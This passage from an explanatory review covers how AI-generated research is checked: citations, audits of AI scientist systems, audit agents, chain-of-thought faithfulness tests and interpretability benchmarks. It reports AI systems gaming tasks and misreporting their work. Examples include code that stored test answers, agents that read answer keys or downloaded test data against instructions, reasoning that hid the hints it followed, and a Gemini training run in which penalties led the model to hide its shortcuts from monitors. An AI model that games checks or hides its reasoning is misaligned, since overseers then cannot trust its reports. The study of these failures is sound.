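The exact conditions matter too. In some number systems, 1 + 1 = 0, so adding a number has the same effect as subtracting it. The permanent and the determinant are then equal, and both are easy to calculate, so a theorem would be false if it said the permanent is hard to calculate in every number system. VP and VNP still differ in those systems, but mathematicians have to use a different formula to prove it.

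A separate problem arises if the Lean proof differs from the one written for people. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) mentions three researchers who raised this objection to earlier AI-written work. When the two proofs differ, the written one may contain mistakes or mislead readers about why the theorem is true. The theorem still holds if its formal statement is right, because the Lean proof is sufficient on its own.

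### Why data cannot give the same guarantee

Lean can show that a conclusion follows from its premises. In mathematics, the premises are definitions and axioms, but an empirical claim also depends on facts about the world, which Lean cannot check. It could confirm that the adjustment formula for the kidney-stone data follows from the causal graph, but not that the graph is right, for instance that frailty did not affect both the choice of treatment and recovery.

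The system that answered "B" to the kidney-stone question, with accurate figures and working code, would therefore pass most of the checks in ScientistOne and similar systems. In the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, an agent could attach the same figures as evidence and raise its belief that B is better. ClaimGarden would not reopen the claim unless some of the evidence changed.

The critic in ScientistOne or the inspector in EviGraph might detect the confounding by stone size, but both rely on the judgement of language models, which often fail to detect when data cannot answer a causal question. Even the conclusion of a randomised trial would depend on facts outside the evidence chain, such as whether staff followed the assigned treatments and recorded outcomes correctly.

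## How often do the citations and evidence links hold up?

Suppose an AI system writes that a vaccine remained 91% effective and cites a paper. The paper has to exist and support the claim by reporting a figure of about 91%. If the citation is also meant to show where the answer came from, the system must have answered differently than it would have without the paper. A database search can show whether the paper exists, but someone has to read it to judge whether it supports the claim. Testing whether it influenced the answer requires running the system again without the paper.

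### References to papers that do not exist

Invented references have become much more common in published research. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* describes an audit, published in The Lancet, of 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. The research team used AI to check 97.1 million references and found 4,046 fake ones, about one in 24,000, spread across 2,810 papers. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), one paper in 2,828 contained an invented reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers.

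Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in journal articles and preprints, and estimated that 146,932 invented references appeared in 2025 alone. This is much larger than the Lancet team's total, but the two are hard to compare because the Lancet team counted the fakes it identified in biomedical papers, while Yin estimated a total across several fields. Yin also found that invented references were especially common in manuscripts whose wording suggested AI assistance, which supports the view that language models caused much of the rise.

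AI researchers' own papers also contain invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 papers with at least one invented reference at three conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025. Half were from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025.

Agents that search for papers invent references less often. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) asked seven research agents, five times each, to find up to 20 older articles about how a heart protein binds calcium. Five of the seven, including those using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, never invented a reference. Even Opus 4.8, which did best, found on average only 53.7% of the 19 papers that experts had chosen, and checking the references in its report would not reveal the missing ones.

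### Real papers that do not support the claim

The vaccine example comes from *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026), which gave agents unsolved biomedical questions and examined 4,863 of their citations. One agent named the right trial and reported the vaccine's efficacy roughly correctly, but the reference number it gave led to an eye study that never mentions a vaccine.

About 34 of the citations, or 0.7%, did not lead to a real paper. Of the rest, 15.9% led to a paper that did not support the claim. Language models made these judgements, and a judge from a different model family put the share at 10.6%. No medical experts have checked either figure. Even the lower one implies about 500 unsupported citations, roughly 15 times the number that did not lead to a real paper. This ratio may differ in other subjects. Jeong contrasts these results with AI-written mathematics, where Son and colleagues found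 that almost 54% of references did not exist.

Support rates look worse in general web research. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write reports on questions from a set of 130. Software matched each claim to its link and opened the page, and a language model judged whether the page supported the claim. For the eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right topic, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, and GPT-5.4 scored 48%. All of these models now have successors.

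More searching made the citations worse. When the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models mixed up facts from the many pages they had read.

The scoring method may also have lowered these figures. If a passage ended with a citation, the software applied that citation to every uncited sentence before it, including sentences it may not have been meant to support. A claim also counted as unsupported when the judge was uncertain. The judge received only 5,000 characters of each page for the relevance check, and if the same limit applied to the support check, the judge would have missed any evidence further down the page.

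Other tests give quite different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. It also cites DRACO, a benchmark of 100 tasks based on real use of the search service Perplexity, on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy. These benchmarks differ in their questions and in how strictly they judge support, so there is no single error rate for AI citations. When an agent has access to search, a working link is much weaker evidence than it appears that the source supports the claim.

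### Sources that did not shape the answer

Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, tested how individual sources influenced a model's answer. Their system retrieved ten documents and asked a small language model whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model correctly answered that both were American and cited the two documents that the benchmark lists as evidence. Faizan and Alharthi then removed each document, one at a time, and had the model answer again.

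Each document received an influence score from 0 to 1, with 80% of the score based on changes in the answer's wording and 20% on changes in its citations. One of the two cited documents fell below the threshold for influence, while seven uncited documents were above it. By this measure, a citation can lead to a real document that supports the claim but had little influence on the answer.

The example is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the threshold depended on the median score for that question. The average score was 0.97, so even the cited document with "weak" influence must have scored about 0.7 or more. The small model apparently rewrote most of its answer whichever document was missing, and rewording counts as influence in the score. The score can also miss real influence, because the model would still answer "yes" if removing a document lowered the probability of "yes" from 90%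 to 60%.

The example also doesn't show how common the problem is. Faizan and Alharthi ran their system on 7,405 questions as well, where it averaged 72% for citing the right documents and answered 54% of the questions correctly. They left out the influence test in this run because it would have required about eleven answers to each question.

Zhang and Li's experiment with swapped genes gives clearer evidence. If the agents that still answered "PECAM1" after the swap had cited the original data, the citation would have been real and would have supported their answer, even though the data had not determined it.

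### An audit of 75 papers written by AI systems

Meng and colleagues used their Chain-of-Evidence standard to audit 75 papers by five AI research systems, including ScientistOne. Each system wrote three papers on each of five computing problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro. The audit had four checks:

- Scores: the researchers ran the submitted program again and compared its score with the one in the paper. They allowed a difference of 1%, or more if the score varied between runs.
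- Rules: language models looked for code that broke the rules of the task, for example by storing the answers to known test cases.
- References: software looked up every reference in academic databases, and a language model examined near matches.
- Methods: language models compared the description of the method with the code, and failed a paper only if it described a fundamentally different algorithm.

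People confirmed all the failures flagged by the checks on scores, rules and references, and reviewed a sample of the judgements about methods. The results were:

| System | Score confirmed | Broke the rules | Invented references | Method matches code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist-v2 | 5 of 12 | 10 of 15 | 0 of 159 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 3 of 196 | 3 of 15 |
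| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 42 of 201 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 1 of 15 | 21 of 222 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 337 | 14 of 15 |

The score check covers only 12 papers per system because one problem's score depends on the speed of the hardware.

Some failures were much more serious. AI Scientist-v2 reported a score of 25.39 for a program that scored 22.79. The higher number came from a different version, which the system had tested in a side experiment. Both numbers were in its logs, so a check that only searched the logs for 25.39 would have passed the paper. One DeepScientist paper treated a measure where lower is better as a score to maximise, which made the worst result look like the best.

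Many of AutoResearchClaw's failures on scores had more innocent causes. Some of its programs needed files that were missing when the researchers reran them, and others had used a slightly different evaluator. Its three "invented" references were all the same real paper under a wrong title that came from a list supplied with the software. Its failures on methods are harder to excuse, because the agent that wrote the papers could not see how the program worked and made up names and descriptions for the algorithms. DeepScientist and AI-Researcher wrote their references from memory, which led to far more invented references.

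ScientistOne did best or tied for best on every check, but its developers designed the audit and adapted the other four systems to the tasks. They advise against comparing AI Scientist-v2 with the others on rules and methods, because its usual instructions for machine-learning experiments conflicted with these tasks. In ScientistOne's one failure, its paper described a search guided by a language model, but the program was a fixed routing method that never called one.

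Retrieval probably explains why none of the 337 references were invented, since AI Scientist-v2 also took its references from databases and invented none. But the audit did not check whether the cited papers support the sentences that cite them. In Jeong's study, citations that failed to support the text were far more common than invented references among agents that could search.

A reader could not have identified the unreliable papers by how clearly they were written. An automated reviewer gave papers from AI Scientist-v2, DeepScientist and AI-Researcher an average of 3.1 out of 4 for clarity, compared with 3.0 for those from ScientistOne.

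### What 936 agents caught and missed

In another study, agents checked each other's work on a much larger scale. The preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*, appeared on 19 November 2026. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, attributes it to Schmidgall, Ahmad and 41 co-authors, and Maier (2026) summarises its results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies, most of them experiments on small open language models. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

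The agents were good at checking numbers. In the first laboratory, 20 of the 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication, 32 times in total. When agents recomputed headline findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested.

A ledger can link a number to a genuine output file, but the number can still be misleading. The agents founded a journal, and its editor, also an agent, read the code of three submissions during a pause in normal reviewing. Within 15 minutes, it found a serious problem in each. One program looked up the answer key, another gave a model the functions it was supposed to discover, and a third replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor's warning, another agent found leaked answers in its own study and withdrew it. Without the leak, the study's accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer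 statistically significant.

Reviewers that read only the text did much worse. They found the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts, but made the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, even though these disclosed the limitation. The editor wrote that such reviewers cannot distinguish disclosed weaknesses from hidden ones.

Running code helped separate serious objections from minor ones. A guest editor turned 276 reviewer criticisms into scripts and ran them on the studies' data. Of the 156 criticisms that reviewers had called major, 77 overturned the main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. An author who trusted these labels would have made many needless changes and ignored some fatal flaws.

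The agents also interpreted their results poorly. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. This is a mistake even if every number is correct, because a study with too little data can easily miss a real effect. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by a model's usage limit and described them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

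Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the AI agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans. The evidence is limited. Two Gemini models compared the text of 202 agent studies with that of similar human preprints and rated the agents' work about two points higher out of ten for rigour. According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured process for replicating results. Text-only ratings may also be unreliable, because all 21 such judges the researchers tested failed a simple check with scrambled words.

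### Can audit agents help people find errors?

A person may not have time to read all the code and logs an AI system produces. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI assistant could help. Their research system, also called DiscoveryAgent, records every step, and an audit agent can search this record, answer questions about it and rerun analyses.

The researchers had the system write a paper about predicting the effects of protein mutations, then changed some claims so they no longer matched the records. Eight people had an hour to find errors. Four had only the paper and the code, while the other four also had the saved records and an audit agent.

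| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |

Queen and colleagues report that the group with the audit agent found 14 times as many valid errors as the group without it. The improvement is large, but the ratio is very uncertain because the group without the agent found only one planted error. If it had found two, the ratio would have been 7. The experiment also can't show how much of the benefit came from the detailed records, since a general AI assistant with only the paper and code might have helped too. The 19 other problems reported with the audit agent's help could have been genuine errors or false alarms.

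A second experiment tested the value of the records more directly. Queen and colleagues took 50 claims about classifying stars from each of three systems and exaggerated 25 of them. The systems were DiscoveryAgent, Kosmos (an autonomous system that delivers its findings at the end of a run) and a coding agent. AI auditors using GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for the altered claims. With DiscoveryAgent's records, they achieved an F1 of 0.965 out of 1. Without any records, F1 was 0.27 for DiscoveryAgent's claims and 0.14 for Kosmos's. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67.

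The auditors did less well with the records from the other two systems, partly because the evidence was harder to find. One altered claim from Kosmos gave the share of data covering a particular band of light as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a separate file that the dataset summary pointed to. In the coding agent's report, the researchers deleted a warning that the same data had been used to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the deletion.

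Planted errors are easier to define than real ones because the correct value is somewhere in the records. If the original analysis was wrong, a report can match the records and still be false. An audit agent also helped uncover a real problem in the protein project when it traced some of the system's predictions to a file of test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against instructions. The researchers went back to an earlier saved state, blocked such downloads and reran the later stages. They excluded Kosmos from the same comparison because it had also retrieved the benchmark's answers from the internet.

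## Does a model's written reasoning show what produced its answer?

The records that an audit agent searches rarely show why a system preferred one conclusion to another. The system's chain of thought may show this, but only if it faithfully reflects how the system reached its conclusion.

A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, based on the question and everything it has written so far. The question can therefore affect the answer through the reasoning, or it can lead the model directly to an answer that it would give whatever the reasoning contained. Training often does nothing to rule out the second possibility. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, for instance, favours correct answers whether or not the reasoning describes how the model found them.

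*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which Barez and colleagues first released in 2025, sets four requirements for a faithful chain of thought: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Roughly, the written steps must affect the answer, and the text must include everything that mattered and nothing else. In one example, a problem requires adding 5 cm, 12 cm and 13 cm. If the prompt includes a false hint that the total is 32 cm, a model may write 32 instead of 30 without mentioning the hint. A reader would then mistake an error that came from the prompt for a slip in arithmetic.

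### Planting a hint

A hint test asks a model the same question with and without a hint, then checks whether the reasoning mentions the hint. Suppose a model answers 100 questions correctly, each with four options. Researchers then add a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option, with these invented results:

- 50 answers stay the same.
- 40 answers change to the option in the hint, and the reasoning mentions the hint in 14 of these cases.
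- 10 answers change to one of the other two wrong options.

The simplest score is 14 / 40 = 35%. But any change to a prompt can alter some answers, so a few of the 40 may have moved to the hinted option by chance. Ten answers moved to the other two options, an average of five per option, and the hint can't explain those changes. So about five answers probably moved to the hinted option by chance too. That leaves about 35 changes due to the hint, and the corrected score is 14 / 35 = 40%. This assumes that chance changes are equally likely to land on any wrong option and that the reasoning doesn't mention the hint in those cases.

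*A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) uses a correction factor for the same purpose. *CRoS* (2026) reduces the problem by asking open-ended questions, where a random change is unlikely to match the hint.

Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with prompts that favoured a particular answer, for instance by attributing it to an authority. The prompts influenced the models' answers, but the models' explanations did not mention them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises both studies and extends the hint test to twelve open-weight reasoning models, the newest from early 2026.

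Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, including 198 graduate-level science questions. Among the answers that changed to the hinted option, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and larger models were not consistently better. These figures do not include a correction for chance changes. The type of hint also made a large difference:

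| What the hint claimed | Changed answers where the reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata give this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| This answer came from unauthorised access to the answer key | 79.4% |

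The two influences that models acknowledged least are also the most likely in ordinary research, where an agent often sees its own earlier conclusions and a scientist may mention a preferred explanation. Models may also fail to mention hints that help them. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. So if a data file accidentally contained the correct answer, a model might use it without saying so in its reasoning.

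*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three commercial models from 2025 on 100 medical exam questions. When the prompt wrongly stated that a particular option was correct, ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude acknowledged the hint in 51% of its explanations, while the other two almost never did. A doctor reading the explanation would need to know that the diagnosis came from the prompt and not from the patient's symptoms, even though it may be reasonable for a model to trust a user who states the correct answer.

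### Removing evidence and steps

Afolabi and colleagues also tested whether the evidence in a model's explanation had affected its answer. The model listed up to five reasoning steps, each with a short quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quotation at a time in the question and asked again. The answer changed only about 10% of the time. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review, describes this as the closest existing test of faithfulness in clinical reasoning.

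The 10% figure doesn't show that the other 90% of steps were irrelevant. One question describes a baby with recurrent infections, light skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together suggest a rare genetic condition called Chediak–Higashi syndrome. A model that used the silver hair in its reasoning might still reach the same diagnosis without it, because the other signs also suggest that condition.

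Average accuracy fell by one to five percentage points after the removals in Afolabi and colleagues' study, so the removals must have made more correct answers wrong than wrong answers correct. Afolabi and colleagues nevertheless claim that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, and interpret this as a sign that the explanations were rationalisations. Their claim compares the percentage of wrong answers that were corrected with the percentage of correct answers that became wrong, but the two groups differ greatly in size. ChatGPT-5, for example, initially had 92 correct answers and only eight wrong ones, so a few corrected answers produced a high correction rate.

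Other tests change the written reasoning instead of the question. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes or rewording it. According to Young's summary, the effect on the answer varied considerably between tasks. On 486 medical questions in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing any single step changed the answer less than 2% of the time. In such cases, the reasoning may be "decoration" that has no effect on accuracy, or "scaffolding" that greatly improves accuracy even though no single step is essential. Researchers have to compare the model's accuracy with and without reasoning to tell which it is.

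### Training on correct answers alone

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied how reinforcement learning affects whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning and whether someone else could reach the same answer from that reasoning. Either can be true without the other. For example, a model may write a clear proof after it has already settled on an answer, or rely on notes too vague for anyone else to follow.

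The measure of dependence is called causal importance of reasoning (CIR). The researchers cut the reasoning off after each token (a word or part of a word) and make the model answer immediately:

CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

T is the number of tokens in the reasoning, and pₖ is the probability that the model gives its eventual answer after only the first k of them. JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much two probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. CIR is close to zero if pₖ is 95% before the reasoning starts and stays there, and high if pₖ stays at 25% until the last step and then jumps to 95%.

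For the second measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), software deletes the final answer from the reasoning and passes the rest to another language model, GPT-4o mini. This verifier answers twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is the share of cases in which the two answers agree. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive because reasoning can score well even if some necessary steps are missing.

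They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and rewarded it only for correct answers. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR on 17, so the training did not reliably improve the reasoning. Both measures rose consistently only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points. On geometry problems, the reasoning began to include useful calculations such as slopes and line equations. On problems about rearranging a grid of numbers, accuracy could improve while the reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

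A further experiment supports the view that some of this text was unnecessary. Yu and colleagues trained other copies of the model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended up below 0.15, these copies were on average about five percentage points more accurate than the copies that reasoned first, but on the other tasks they were 18 points less accurate.

Yu and colleagues found two ways to improve the reasoning. The first was supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions from o3-mini before reinforcement learning. On eight tasks where CIR and SR had both been close to zero, 64 examples per task were enough to raise CIR to about 0.4 and SR to about 0.65 by the end of reinforcement learning, and accuracy also improved. Because so few examples had this effect, the declines may not apply to models that learn from worked solutions before reinforcement learning. The second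 way was to add CIR or SR to the reward, which improved both measures without reducing accuracy.

Similarly, removing all rewards for faithfulness from the medical system in *MedAgent-R1* (2026) raised its fabrication rate from 4.7% to 28.5% but lowered its accuracy by only 0.32 percentage points. A benchmark that scored only the answers would hardly have detected this decline in the quality of reasoning.

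### Penalising what a model writes

Developers might be tempted to punish a model whenever its reasoning mentions cheating, and one training run at Google did this by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports that a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task as intended, also applied to the model's written reasoning.

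*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% increase applies to the number of shortcuts, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the model was cheating much less.

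In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, the frequency of these words stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

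The rewards Yu and colleagues propose depend on how useful the reasoning is, not on whether it mentions something undesirable. They could still have side effects, such as a model learning to raise CIR by delaying a decision it could have made earlier.

### Whether the measures agree

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A short text cannot report everything that happens in a model, so omitting a hint does not prove that the rest is false. They collected cases where three small models had followed a hint without mentioning it, then replaced the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers, even though it failed the hint test.

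Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of a hint's influence passed through the reasoning. They gave each model the original question without the hint, together with the reasoning it had written after seeing the hint. When the hint was a professor's opinion, this reasoning made the hinted answer more likely even though it did not mention the professor, so it was evidently part of the cause. But it could still mislead a reader, who would see an apparently independent argument for an answer that someone had suggested.

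Zaman and Srivastava also argue, less convincingly, that single explanations are often just incomplete. Their evidence is that when one of the models wrote 16 explanations after a professor's hint, the chance that at least one mentioned the hint was close to 90%. However, a model that acknowledged the hint in only one attempt out of ten would have an 81% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 0.81), and a user normally reads only one explanation. The language model that judged whether an explanation mentioned the hint was also unreliable, although the results of the ellipsis test held up when the researchers kept only explanations that contained no words from the hint.

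Scores for the same test and the same text can differ widely depending on the scoring method. For Young's main results, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. A second method searched for keywords and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three language models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with Claude as the judge and 94.8% with the keyword method, while Qwen3.5-27B moved from seventh of the twelve models to first. The scores differ partly because a keyword search counts any mention of the hint, even if the model dismisses it. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) therefore warns against comparing scores from studies that used different methods.

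In two other results, measures correlated more strongly when they scored the same changes to the reasoning than when they intervened in different ways. *The Reliance Hypothesis* (2026) used three ways of scoring the same changes and found correlations of at least 0.67. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) compared its own measure with several others on one small model and found correlations of only about 0.10 to 0.30. Those tests intervene in different ways, for instance by altering the text or by making the model forget a reasoning step.

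### Finding errors in imperfect reasoning

Written reasoning can reveal a mistake even when it is incomplete. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from 2025, used one language model to look for cheating in another model's work on programming tasks. The monitor could detect cheating far more effectively when it read the chain of thought than when it saw only the actions and outputs. GPT-4o could do this even though it was weaker than the model it monitored.

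Researchers have also found errors in scientific agents this way, such as the agent that chose PECAM1 by elimination and the one that submitted a molecule it had already rejected. Written admissions like these are good evidence that something went wrong, but their absence is much weaker evidence that a result is sound.

Someone who sees only the final answer may miss even problems the model wrote down in its reasoning. In Young's study, a rough keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Some final answers may have been too short to mention the hint. The same gap could partly explain why ChatGPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never acknowledged hints in the medical study, which examined the explanations in their answers. A laboratory that saves an agent's answers and code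 but discards its reasoning would lose much of this evidence.

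## How are methods for reading a model's internals tested?

A model's written reasoning can leave out whatever produced its answer, and protein and gene-activity models write no reasoning. Researchers who have a model's files can look inside it instead. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Activations are easy to record but hard to interpret. Some methods only look for correlations in the activations, while others test causation by changing the activations and checking whether the output changes.

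### Finding information in activations

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property from a model's activations. For example, a researcher could record the activations while the model reads 500 abstracts about clinical trials and 500 about other research, then train a probe to tell the two apart. If the probe works on new abstracts, the activations contain information about whether a text describes a trial. This shows only a correlation, because the model may not use that information.

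Even an accurate probe may reveal little about what a model has learned. In *SAEBench* (2025), probes were 94% accurate on a trained language model and 84% accurate on an untrained one with random weights. The untrained model's activations still depended on the words in the text, which was enough to classify most examples.

A probe can find only a property that someone thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such list. Because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, SAEs rely on the hypothesis that a model represents each concept as a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. An SAE approximates a list of activations, x, as a sum of these directions:

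x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is the direction of one feature, and each z is how active that feature is. Training adjusts the SAE so that the sum stays close to x while almost every z is zero. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the small open model Gemma-2 2B with 73,728 features, or 32 for every number in x. Only 80 to 320 features were active at a time.

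A language model usually labels each feature after reading the texts that activate it most. Early SAEs had features for DNA sequences and legal terms, and researchers have since looked for features in biological models too. Because a label only describes a correlation, researchers can test whether the feature affects the output by turning it up while the model is writing, which is known as steering. If a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, turning it up should make the model write about the bridge.

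### Measuring effects inside the model

Attribution scores estimate how much the output would change if one part of the model had a different activation. They use the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a tiny change in the activation. Suppose an activation is 2.0 in one run and 0.5 in another, and the model's score for the correct answer rises by 3 per unit of activation. Replacing 2.0 with 0.5 should then change that score by about 3 × (0.5 − 2.0) = −4.5. The true effect may differ because the rate can change between 2.0 and 0.5. Integrated gradients refines the estimate by averaging the rate over several points between the two values.

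Activation patching measures the effect directly by making the replacement and running the rest of the model. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, give an example in which a model adds 17 and 25. If it uses the method taught in schools, it adds 7 and 5 to get 12, writes 2 and carries 1. For 30 + 47, it carries 0. A researcher runs the model on both sums, then copies the activations that supposedly hold the carry from the second run into the first. The answer to 17 + 25 shows what the patch did:

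- 32 is the predicted answer if these activations hold the carry, because the tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the ones digit is still 2.
- 42 means that the patch had no effect on the answer.
- 77 means that the patch replaced the whole problem, not only the carry.

In Pearl's notation, the patch is do(carry = 0), an intervention on a variable inside the model. One correct prediction could be luck, so researchers repeat the test with many pairs of sums. Exact patching needs a separate run for each part tested, which makes it too slow for a full search of a large model. Attribution can score every part in a few runs.

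### Tests with a known answer

Nobody fully knows how an ordinary language model works, so some researchers build test models whose mechanism they know. Tracr compiles a human-written program into a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. InterpBench supplies partly synthetic models that implement specified circuits, which are sets of components and connections that together perform a task.

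Mueller and colleagues trained a model of this kind and measured the probability that a method ranks a true connection above a false one. The best attribution method scored 0.81. Exact patching of one connection at a time scored 0.28, worse than the 0.44 for random rankings. They suggest that exact patching may do badly because they could only run it on fewer examples, and because the effects of removing connections individually may not predict the effect of removing several together.

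RAVEL uses ordinary language models but relies on facts with an agreed structure. A city has a country, a continent and a language, and a method must find activations that control only one of these. For example, a researcher copies the activations thought to control the country from "Tokyo" to "Paris". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give its language as French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the others stay the same.

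### The two tracks of MIB

MIB, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compares methods on standard tasks. Its circuit track includes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the next word should be "Mary". The evaluator keeps a proposed circuit intact and replaces the activations of everything else with those from a different sentence. The circuit's faithfulness, f, is the share of the model's preference for the correct answer that survives:

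f = (preference with the circuit − preference with nothing intact) / (preference of the full model − preference with nothing intact)

If the three preferences are 4, 1 and 5, then f = (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. MIB calculates f for circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them, and summarises the results in two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f across sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better.

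A circuit can have an f of 1.5 if it leaves out parts of the model that favour the wrong answer. This raises CPR, which rewards finding the parts that help, but worsens CMD, which rewards reproducing the model's behaviour, including its faults. CMD is therefore more relevant for understanding why a scientific model makes mistakes.

Random circuits have a CMD of about 0.7. The best method overall, a form of attribution with integrated gradients, scored between 0.01 and 0.04 on the sentences about names but 0.22 on harder school science questions. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports newer results from a public competition, where combining several methods raised the best CPR for the name task on GPT-2 from 2.30 to 2.43. CMD improved by at most 0.01 on any task, partly because it was already close to zero on the easy tasks.

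MIB's other track tests whether a method can find a particular variable, such as the carry in addition. Its main score is the share of patches that produce the predicted answer. These are averages across the layers of Llama-3.1 8B, and the last two rows come from the competition:

| What the researchers swap | Country of a city | Carry in addition | Position of the correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
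| All activations at one point | 47% | 35% | 46% |
| Selected neurons | 53% | 47% | 66% |
| Selected SAE features | 50% | 38% | 58% |
| Directions learned for this variable | 58% | 54% | 77% |
| Directions learned with a simple non-linear step | 70% | 53% | not tested |
| Directions learned with a small extra network | 70% | not tested | 81% |

SAE features did worse than neurons on all three variables. The learned directions had an advantage because they were trained using the same variable they were tested on. No method did well on the carry, and results on Gemma-2 2B were at chance. The models may not use a carry at all, in which case the benchmark tests for a variable that does not exist in them.

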